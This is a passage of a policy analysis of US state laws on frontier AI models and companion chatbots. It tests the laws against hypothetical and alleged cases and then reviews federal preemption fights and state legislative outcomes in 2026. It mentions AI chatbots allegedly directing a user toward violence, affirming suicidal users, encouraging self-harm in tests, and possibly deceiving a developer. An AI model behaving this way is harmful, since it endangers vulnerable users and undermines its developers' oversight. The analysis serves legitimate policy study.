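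The laws mostly do not cover the delusion itself. SB 1119 requires operators to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be conscious or to have a special understanding of the user, but only when the user is a child. Washington requires operators to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age, but this does not address the delusion of a man who is looking for a body for his AI, because he already knows that it is not human.

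SB 53 is also a poor fit, even though an attack near an airport might have killed more than 50 people. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover ordinary attacks by people. It does cover conduct by a model that had no meaningful human oversight and would be murder if a human did it. Someone who persuades another person to kill can be guilty of murder, so a prosecutor could argue that a chatbot's persuasion is covered. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the definition excludes a murder that a human directs a model to commit. The Gavalas complaint alleges that the model directed the human, and the statute does not make clear whether that counts.

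Even if it does, Google would have had no completed catastrophe to report. Any duty to report would also depend on whether the version of Gemini he used exceeded the compute threshold. So a developer could have no clear duty to tell any state official that its chatbot had allegedly sent an armed man towards an airport.

### Sixty deaths in sixty conversations

Suppose a frontier developer updates its assistant, and the new version tends to agree with users who say they would be better off dead. Over five months, 60 people kill themselves, each after a separate conversation with it.

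The total is above the 50 casualties in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the deaths must arise from a "single incident". A prosecutor could argue that the faulty update was the incident. The wording makes this difficult, because the incident has to involve the model *doing* one of the listed things, and the model caused the harm in 60 conversations. The bill's history also weakens the argument, since legislators deleted "scheme" and "course of conduct" from an earlier version.

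Restoring those words would not be enough, because encouraging suicide is not on SB 53's list and California generally treats it as a different crime from murder. A model that causes 60 suicides would therefore probably fall outside the definition, even if all the deaths counted together. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's frontier act use the same definition.

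If a frontier law counted every death with a possible link to a chatbot, every popular model would soon qualify as a catastrophic risk. Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular chatbots, and some of them will die by suicide regardless of what the chatbots say. The category would then no longer help officials find the models that could assist a biological attack. A useful rule would need a standard for causation and a set period for counting deaths.

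The companion-chatbot laws let families sue, but mostly one at a time. Under SB 243, each family can try to show that a defective protocol caused an injury. A family whose child died can also use SB 1119. If a prosecutor proved one intentional violation that affected 60 children, the maximum penalty would be $900,000. It would be much higher if the same violation affected every child who used the assistant.

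No one is required to tell the state about a pattern of deaths. Under SB 243, operators report the number of referrals to crisis services each year, but not the number of deaths. Lawyers may notice the pattern first, as they did when they brought coordinated cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, but by then many people may have died.

A count of children's deaths would require little extra work from operators. Once an operator knows that a child has died because of conversations with its chatbot, SB 1119 already requires it to notify a parent if practicable and preserve the relevant chats. The legislature could have also required it to send the attorney general a short notice. Operators have no similar duty for adults to which a reporting requirement could be added.

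### Stolen model weights

Thieves copy the weights of a large developer's unreleased frontier model. As far as anyone knows, nobody is hurt.

The chatbot laws do not apply to this case. Under SB 53, the theft is not a critical safety incident until it results in death or bodily injury, and the New York and Illinois laws have the same limit. Thieves who want the model for a weapon may need months to use it. If the developer has to report the theft only after the weapon hurts someone, the report comes too late to prevent the attack.

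The developer's safety plan gives the attorney general another way to act. The plan must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, and the company must follow it. If the plan promised that two employees would approve every copy, and the thieves succeeded because one employee could approve a copy alone, the company could owe up to $1 million. But the attorney general would first have to learn about the theft. In Illinois, starting in 2028, an outside auditor may discover that the company broke its promise.

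An employee may be free to report an incident that the company does not have to report. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights that causes only property damage. This definition does not determine what companies must report, but it helps determine which employees get special protection, so those employees probably include the engineers who guard the weights. One of these engineers could tell the attorney general about the theft if she had reasonable cause to believe that it created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

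The office that administers New York's act can add reporting requirements, and it might be able to use that power to make companies report thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, though a developer could object that the legislature deliberately left such thefts out. Other laws may also require disclosure, for instance to investors, but those disclosures would not necessarily reach officials who understand AI.

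### Suppressed test results

An engineer at a company that runs a companion chatbot finds that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 1 of every 200 test conversations with simulated teenagers. Her manager has removed the result from the risk assessment, and she wants to report him.

Neither SB 243 nor SB 1119 protects whistleblowers, but California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. She may report to a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

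In August 2027 she would have a strong case. SB 1119 requires the assessment to summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each kind of harm it covers, so leaving one out is probably a violation. If the manager recorded the result honestly but did nothing about it, that could also be a violation, because the company must reasonably mitigate the risks it identifies.

Her position is weaker before July 1, 2027, because SB 243 requires a self-harm protocol but no risk assessment. She would have to argue that the hidden result shows the company has no real protocol, or that the company is deceiving consumers. She will have the same problem after that date if the tests concern adults, because SB 1119's assessment covers only children.

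The general law also does not protect contractors, or employees who report a danger that is not illegal, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If a company retaliates, the state can fine it up to $10,000 per violation, an amount SB 53 did not raise for frontier developers. The employee can also sue for damages.

New York's general whistleblower law is stronger on both points. According to the Institute, it covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. Although the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, an engineer who reports a dangerous chatbot may be better protected in New York than in California, which passed special rules for AI workers.

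California's gap is therefore narrower than its chatbot laws suggest. It affects contractors, employees who discover lawful but dangerous behaviour, and staff who would report a problem only through an anonymous internal channel. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide such a channel, but only for staff who deal with critical safety incidents. The Institute thinks other employees of these developers can most likely use it to report violations of any law, but a company might turn them away.

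### Reminders and deadlines

Two laws conflict when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. Differences between state laws more often add to a company's costs, because it has to do more than any one state requires.

Differences in reminder intervals only make compliance more expensive. New York requires a reminder every three hours, and Washington, Georgia and Connecticut require one every hour for minors. From July 2027 California will require notices to children "periodically" during long interactions. An operator that reminds all children every hour would probably comply everywhere. It can also vary the interval by state, but then it needs to know where each user is. The reminders may burden users more than the company, since frequent notices are annoying and there is little evidence that they weaken attachment.

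A developer that reports an incident to New York, Illinois and California within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. It has to send three reports about the same event, which is a small burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. The legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* nevertheless describes New York's act as another unique state standard, partly because of its 72-hour deadline.

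### Checking ages without collecting too much

To protect children, an operator needs some idea of which users are children, but data minimisation means collecting no more personal information than necessary. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado requires an age estimate for every user and Georgia requires one for some users.

Errors make the problem worse. If an operator has 10 million adult users and its software misclassifies 5% of them as children, 500,000 adults will have to accept a child's settings or provide more evidence of their age. Some will have to upload an identity document to continue a private conversation.

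SB 1119 lets an operator avoid age checks by giving everyone the protections meant for children. This approach collects the least data, but adults would also face the two-hour daily limit until the operator actually knew they were adults. Most companies will probably prefer to check ages.

An operator can delete age-check data within 24 hours, as Georgia requires, and still have evidence for California's audits, which will examine compliance with the rules on age. It can keep records of its method and error rates without keeping the face scans, and Georgia allows longer retention where another law permits it.

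### Telling a parent

A 16-year-old tells a chatbot that he plans to kill himself because his father beats him. SB 1119 lets the operator connect him to a crisis line without telling his father. Its rule on notifying parents of an imminent threat has an exception for cases where notifying them would endanger the child.

If the operator learns that he has seriously hurt himself because of the conversations, the act requires the operator to notify a parent "if practicable", and this clause has no exception for a dangerous parent. A court might decide that notifying an abusive father is not practicable, but the legislature could have avoided the doubt by repeating the exception.

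Even the exception intrudes on the boy's privacy. To judge whether a parent is dangerous, the operator has to examine what the boy has said about his family, perhaps in conversations he thought nobody would read. Choosing between his privacy and his safety is difficult, but the operator does not have to break one law to obey another.

### Deleting chats or keeping them

Deleting a child's conversations with a chatbot protects her privacy, but it also destroys records that an auditor, a prosecutor or a bereaved family may need to find out what the chatbot told her.

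SB 1119 deals with part of this problem by requiring that memory be turned off, so the chatbot cannot use old conversations in new ones, while still letting the company store them. This also helps operators comply with the Oregon and Georgia laws, which require a stronger response when a user keeps showing signs of crisis. The operator needs a record that it has already made a referral, and SB 1119 allows it to use information necessary for a child's safety.

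However, the operator's duty to keep chats starts only when it notifies a parent of an imminent threat, or when it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. An operator that only shows the child a button for the crisis line does not yet have to preserve anything. If it routinely deletes chats after 30 days and the girl dies two months later, the most important conversations may be gone by the time it learns of her death. The act therefore gives a company that fears lawsuits a reason to show the button instead of notifying a parent.

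Preserving chats could also conflict with federal law. Under federal children's privacy rules, a parent can tell an online service to delete personal information it collected from a child under 13. SB 1119 may require the operator to keep the same child's chats for three years. Unless a federal exception applied, the operator would have to delete them, because SB 1119 does not require anything that would violate federal law. A parent who had abused the child might therefore be able to have the evidence deleted.

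SB 53 requires frontier developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but it does not specifically require them to keep a model's activity logs. After an incident such as the Hugging Face attack, those logs may be the best evidence of whether a model deceived its developer.

### Is the split a sound division of labour?

Supporters of separate laws can argue that the two problems need different regulators and different tools. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and some of what they report would help criminals if it became public. Many more companies run chatbots, the people harmed by chatbots are identifiable, and courts have long experience with cases involving injured children. Another reason for a narrow frontier law, given in SB 53's findings, is to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

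The $30 million app strongly supports this view. SB 1119 covers the app because the law's coverage does not depend on the compute threshold. Utah's combined bill, which relied on that threshold for its child-safety rules, would not have covered it.

The obvious alternative is a combined bill, and Nebraska's LB 1083, as introduced, is a good comparison. The table assumes each chatbot has at least a million monthly users.

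| Case | Enacted frontier laws | Enacted chatbot laws | What LB 1083 would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child harmed by a general assistant | Probably nothing | Crisis protocol, reasonable measures, lawsuits | A report to the state within 15 days |
| Child harmed by a $30 million app | Nothing for the app | The same, but no audit before 2032 | The same report |
| Adult drawn into delusion or violence | Probably nothing | Self-harm protocol; violence in a few states | Very little, because its chatbot rules concern minors |
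| Sixty separate suicides | Probably nothing | Separate lawsuits and possible penalties | A report for each child, but not for adults |
| Stolen weights | A report only if someone is hurt | Nothing | A report even if nobody is hurt |
| Suppressed self-harm tests | Nothing specific | An honest assessment, for children only | A ban on false statements about child safety, and protection for employees who report a danger |

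LB 1083 would have improved on the enacted laws in five of the six cases, but those improvements did not require combining the two subjects in one bill. California could add incident reports and whistleblower protection to SB 1119, and a duty to report stolen weights to SB 53, without merging them. The gaps therefore result from how legislators wrote the laws rather than from the decision to have two.

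The Gavalas case is harder to reconcile with separate laws. If the allegations are true, one series of conversations produced both emotional dependence and a plan that might have killed many people. A chatbot regulator would look mainly at the suicide, while a frontier regulator would look for a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escaped model. LB 1083 would not have solved this problem either, because Gavalas was 36. A state could cover such a case by adding to either law a duty to report any serious violence that a chatbot encouraged, whatever the user's age and however many people were hurt.

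## How legislators chose between the two approaches (December 2025 to December 2026)

State legislators made their choices in 2026 under pressure from the White House, which promised to treat child-safety laws more gently than other state AI laws. That gave states a reason to regulate chatbots and leave frontier models alone. But Illinois, Nebraska, Connecticut, Utah and California considered similar proposals under the same pressure, and each reached a different result.

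### The executive order and its exception

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 five months later, on December 11. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), puts pressure on states in three ways:

- A task force in the Justice Department challenges state AI laws in court.
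- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies may attach similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would preempt conflicting state laws.

The Commerce Department's list must include laws that may unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose or report information. Frontier safety-plan laws are an obvious target because they require safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports.

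The exception for child safety appears in a different part of the order, which directs two presidential advisers to draft a law for Congress. The draft must not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on child safety. The exception does not stop the task force from suing over a chatbot law, or the Commerce Department from listing one. It also might not cover rules that protect adults, such as New York's crisis protocol.

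So the exception gave the sponsors of combined bills less legal protection than they may have hoped. It helped them more politically, because an administration that had promised to spare child-safety laws would look bad suing over one. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) credits the exception with removing an obstacle to chatbot laws in both Republican and Democratic states, while the threat of preemption discouraged other AI bills.

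### The White House framework

The recommendations that followed in March 2026 would leave states less room to regulate. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, which would threaten most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require. It also recommends that Congress stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models.

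The framework would spare states' "generally applicable" laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A companion-chatbot law applies only to AI, so it is not generally applicable in the usual sense. Another passage would preserve "particular laws to protect children", but lists them as examples of general laws. Courts could reasonably disagree about whether a statute based on this wording would spare California's SB 1119.

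The framework also proposes federal rules for children's use of AI. Companies would have to offer parental controls, check users' ages, for example by asking a parent, and add features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. But the framework warns Congress against "open-ended liability", so it offers little support for the private lawsuits that California and Oregon allow.

By June the administration was using child safety to bargain for a block on state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the deal under negotiation included passing a federal age-verification requirement, a law on digital replicas of people, and the Kids Online Safety Act. Free speech groups objected.

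### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to divide this work between the federal government and the states. The most important difference is whether federal law would set a ceiling, which state requirements could not exceed, or a floor, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have applied the main duties in the state frontier laws nationwide, including audits and whistleblower protection, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). States could have helped enforce the federal rules, but they could not have regulated model development themselves for three years. They could still have regulated products already in use, including companion chatbots.

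In July the two representatives introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes duties that would fill some gaps in state law. Developers would have to report stolen model weights, and the summary does not limit this duty to cases where someone is hurt. Licensed private organisations would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, a judgement Illinois's auditors do not have to make. The commerce secretary could temporarily halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

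In return, states could not have imposed new duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but says the bill would preserve laws protecting minors. If a state had adopted a single plan covering both subjects, as Nebraska's LB 1083 proposed, Congress would have preempted only the part on catastrophic risk. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

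On November 19, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Two other proposals followed within about two weeks: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws, and call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

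In September, Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a different bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not published the bill's text.

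In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and let states add their own protections. A rival bill from Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz focuses on children under 13. The Daily Signal reports that it would preempt conflicting state laws but let states pass their own rules for that age group. That could leave state rules for teenagers more open to preemption than rules for younger children.

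| Federal measure | Stage | State frontier laws | State companion-chatbot laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | In force since December 2025 | Risk of lawsuits and lost grants | Same risks; the exception covers only the proposal to Congress |
| White House framework | Recommendations, March 2026 | Largely displaced | Unclear |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Replaced by federal rules for three years | Preserved |
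| FRONTIER Act, first version | Introduced July 2026 | Main duties displaced | Laws protecting minors preserved |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Announced November 2026 | Stricter laws survive | Stricter laws survive |
| MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposed by December 4, 2026 | Stricter laws survive | Stricter laws survive |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | In negotiation, September 2026 | Displaced | Unclear |
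| GUARD Act | Passed committee, April 2026 | Not affected | States may add protections |
| Cruz and Schatz's bill | Introduced | Not affected | Conflicting laws displaced |

Industry groups want a ceiling because it would give companies one set of rules. The trade association CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it provides almost no information about the cost of a safety plan or a crisis protocol.

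None of these bills had become law by December 4, 2026. Democrats will control the House from January, which makes a ceiling harder to pass there. Federal policy on frontier models has also changed outside Congress. In February the White House called a Utah bill "unfixable", although that bill required no audit. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

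### Five states, five results

| State | Party of governor | Frontier rules | Companion-chatbot rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Democratic | SB 315 enacted | SB 316 passed the Senate, then failed |
| Nebraska | Republican | LB 1083 failed | LB 525 enacted |
| Connecticut | Democratic | Whistleblower section of SB 5 enacted | SB 5 enacted |
| Utah | Republican | HB 286 failed | HB 438 failed |
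| California | Democratic | SB 53 enacted | SB 243 and SB 1119 enacted |

The table is accurate, but it makes some contrasts look sharper than they are. Illinois, for example, has no general law on companion chatbots, but its legislators considered several chatbot bills. Public Citizen's list of state bills shows that SB 316 passed one chamber before failing, and that three other chatbot bills and the combined bill also failed. Illinois also already had a law against using AI to replace licensed therapists, which is described in Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026).

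Nebraska's legislature never held a final vote on the frontier rules in LB 1083, because a committee replaced the bill's text with that of a chatbot bill. Connecticut's frontier rules require no safety plan. Utah has a law on mental-health chatbots.

Five states are too few to prove a general explanation, but an explanation that predicts the wrong result in any one of them is incomplete.

### Bereaved parents

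Parents can testify for chatbot bills about what a chatbot told their child, whereas a biosecurity expert testifying for a frontier bill has to describe an attack that has not happened. MultiState reports that legislators around the country held hearings on people who had come to rely on chatbots as companions. Megan Garcia and Maria Raine, the mothers of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, attended the Senate Judiciary Committee's unanimous vote to approve the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, according to Tech Oversight (2026).

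This probably explains why so many states considered chatbot bills, but it does not explain which states passed them. Illinois senators heard about families who had lost children to suicide, yet the state enacted only the law on catastrophic risk, whose supporters could cite no victims. Utah's chatbot bill failed too. In California, Garcia's testimony helped the case for SB 243, but Newsom vetoed AB 1064 despite public sympathy for families.

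Bereaved parents seem to have more influence over whether legislators take up a subject than over what the law requires. Legislators who agree that they should protect children still have to choose between requiring a notice every three hours and imposing a ban, and they seldom make that choice based on a parent's story.

### Federal pressure and party control

The four states with frontier rules all have Democratic governors and legislatures. Of the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws, Republicans run four: Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. (Nebraska's legislature is officially nonpartisan but has a conservative majority.) We would expect this pattern if the executive order discouraged Republican states from regulating frontier models but left them free to protect children.

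The histories of individual bills suggest that federal pressure mattered more than party ideology, though ideology alone could produce the same pattern. A Republican sponsored Utah's HB 286, and Tennessee's Republican-controlled House passed its combined bill unanimously, so Republican legislators were evidently willing to vote for safety plans. But defying a Republican president is a greater political risk for a Republican legislator than for a Democrat, and Utah's bill died within weeks of the White House memo.

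The Democratic states of New York, Illinois and Connecticut still enacted frontier rules after Trump signed the order. Goodwin observed in June that the order had not displaced the approach emerging in the states.

Neither party control nor the federal exception explains the chatbot results in Utah and Illinois. Utah's HB 438 failed even though it was the kind of bill the exception describes. Illinois had even less reason to fear federal opposition to SB 316, since its Democratic government was willing to defy the White House on frontier models.

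### Industry support for milder bills

Company support is consistent with the outcome in more of the cases. Google supported Nebraska's chatbot bill, and OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, two trade associations accepted SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064, and OpenAI backed SB 1119 after legislators removed its broadest duty. The governor vetoed AB 1064, which industry had strongly opposed.

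Public Citizen rated how much each chatbot bill on its list would protect minors, and a rough national comparison using those ratings shows that milder bills became law at a much higher rate. By June 23, 2026, only one of the 36 entries rated as protecting minors from manipulative features had become law, in Washington, compared with seven of the 28 rated as protecting minors only from "extreme harms", not counting a Tennessee act that only commissions a study.

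The comparison exaggerates the difference in some ways. The list sometimes counts both a bill and the version that replaced it. Legislators also often weaken a bill to pass it, so a low rating can be a result of the effort to pass a bill as well as a reason it passed. The list reflects one advocacy group's judgment, and SB 1119, one of the stricter bills, became law in September.

Milder bills may do better, but a bill can pass without industry support. Governor Lamont signed Connecticut's SB 5 even though CCIA had opposed it at a hearing in March and asked him on May 7 to veto it, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment". A mild bill can also fail, as SB 316 did despite having the lower rating. OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315, the first law to require audits of frontier developers, is also hard to explain as a simple preference for weak rules.

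Legislative procedure seems to explain some of the remaining differences in outcome. Nebraska's chatbot rules and Connecticut's whistleblower rules both became law as parts of larger bills, so neither had to win a separate final vote. Utah's HB 438, which failed narrowly, was not part of a larger bill.

### What the public wants

Polls show broad support for regulating AI, but pollsters rarely ask people to choose between the two approaches. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 American adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, and 9% chose speed.

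The question combines safety with data security, so someone worried about stolen bank details would give the same answer as someone worried about biological weapons. In late 2026 a poll for Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI. That view is closer to a concern about frontier development, but it doesn't show whether voters would prioritize safety plans over rules for children's chatbots.

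Public opinion is also a poor explanation for differences between states. Support from large majorities in both parties may make legislators more willing to act in general, but it cannot easily explain why Illinois and Nebraska acted on different problems. Voters may also agree with a policy on AI but not care enough for it to affect their vote, so a legislator may be able to ignore them without losing votes.

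### Does one fear crowd out the other?

Some critics have argued that debate over AI catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

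This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide between present harms and catastrophe. But the present harms in the study were problems such as bias, and the researchers did not test whether concern about children's chatbots reduces concern about catastrophe. The finding also may not apply to legislators, who have limited time, staff and committee meetings to divide between issues.

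There is some evidence that child safety and catastrophic risk competed for time in Congress. Senator Cruz cancelled a committee session on bills before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. In September he was working on catastrophic risk with Thune and Klobuchar, so the cancellation may have caused only a delay. The House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

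Child safety may be taking time in Congress away from catastrophic risk, or the children's package may simply have been easier to pass. Congress had been arguing about social media and children for years before it considered a law on frontier models.

### Groups that joined the two causes

Advocacy groups have tried two ways of joining the causes of catastrophic risk and child protection. One is to put both in the same bill, as the Secure AI Project encouraged legislators to do. All four combined bills failed. In Illinois, frontier rules became law only after the sponsor separated them from the child protection plan.

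The other way is to form an alliance and keep the bills separate. Encode co-sponsored SB 53 and later supported SB 1119. On September 16, 2026, organisations concerned with AI catastrophe, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, signed a letter to the Senate with Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they demand binding federal standards for advanced AI, independent evaluations and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further.

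This alliance gave frontier AI regulation the support of groups better known for protecting families and consumers. Its effect on the Senate is unknown. The federal proposals moved towards a floor over the next three months, but the summer's incidents and the November elections are at least as likely as the alliance to have caused that change.

### Is child safety a way in, or a way out?

Supporters of combined bills could reasonably see child safety as a route to wider AI regulation. Republican legislators who might never have sponsored a bill on loss of control were willing to sponsor one that also protected children. Once a state has accepted that an AI company should publish a plan, report incidents and protect employees, it can more easily extend those duties to other risks. California borrowed in the opposite direction when it wrote some of the tools from its frontier law into SB 1119.

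The disadvantage is that legislators can take the popular part and leave the rest, as Nebraska's committee did with LB 1083. A chatbot law also lets a legislator claim to have acted on AI safety, even if the state has done nothing about biological weapons or escaped models. The September letter has the reverse problem for child-safety groups, because it puts its demands on frontier AI first and mentions chatbot rules only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

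In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the technology think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) criticises a legislative "reflex" to protect children from each new technology. Ambrose argues that many bills copy age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media laws without evidence that they work, and recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that banning AI companions for all minors treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike.

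Ambrose's criticism fits some bills better than others. A blanket ban is simple to explain and may deprive some teenagers of a useful product. But rules against encouraging self-harm or pressing a child to stay in a conversation respond to documented chatbot behaviour, and the popularity of these laws does not make them merely symbolic.

Child safety can also serve as cover for another aim. NetChoice suspected this of Tennessee's combined bill, whose rules on catastrophic risk it considered well outside the federal exception. The White House's offer in June paired child safety with the opposite aim. Congress would have protected children online in exchange for blocking state AI laws, perhaps including those on frontier models. This is more worrying for the states because a federal ceiling could remove several states' frontier laws at once, while a weak child-safety clause in a state bill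 does little harm.

Little evidence suggests that working on children's chatbots kept any of the five states from passing a frontier law. California and Connecticut enacted both kinds of rule, and both failed in Utah. Nebraska is the most likely exception. But the White House had written to Utah before Nebraska's senators finished their work, and those senators might have dropped the frontier rules even if nobody had proposed a chatbot law.
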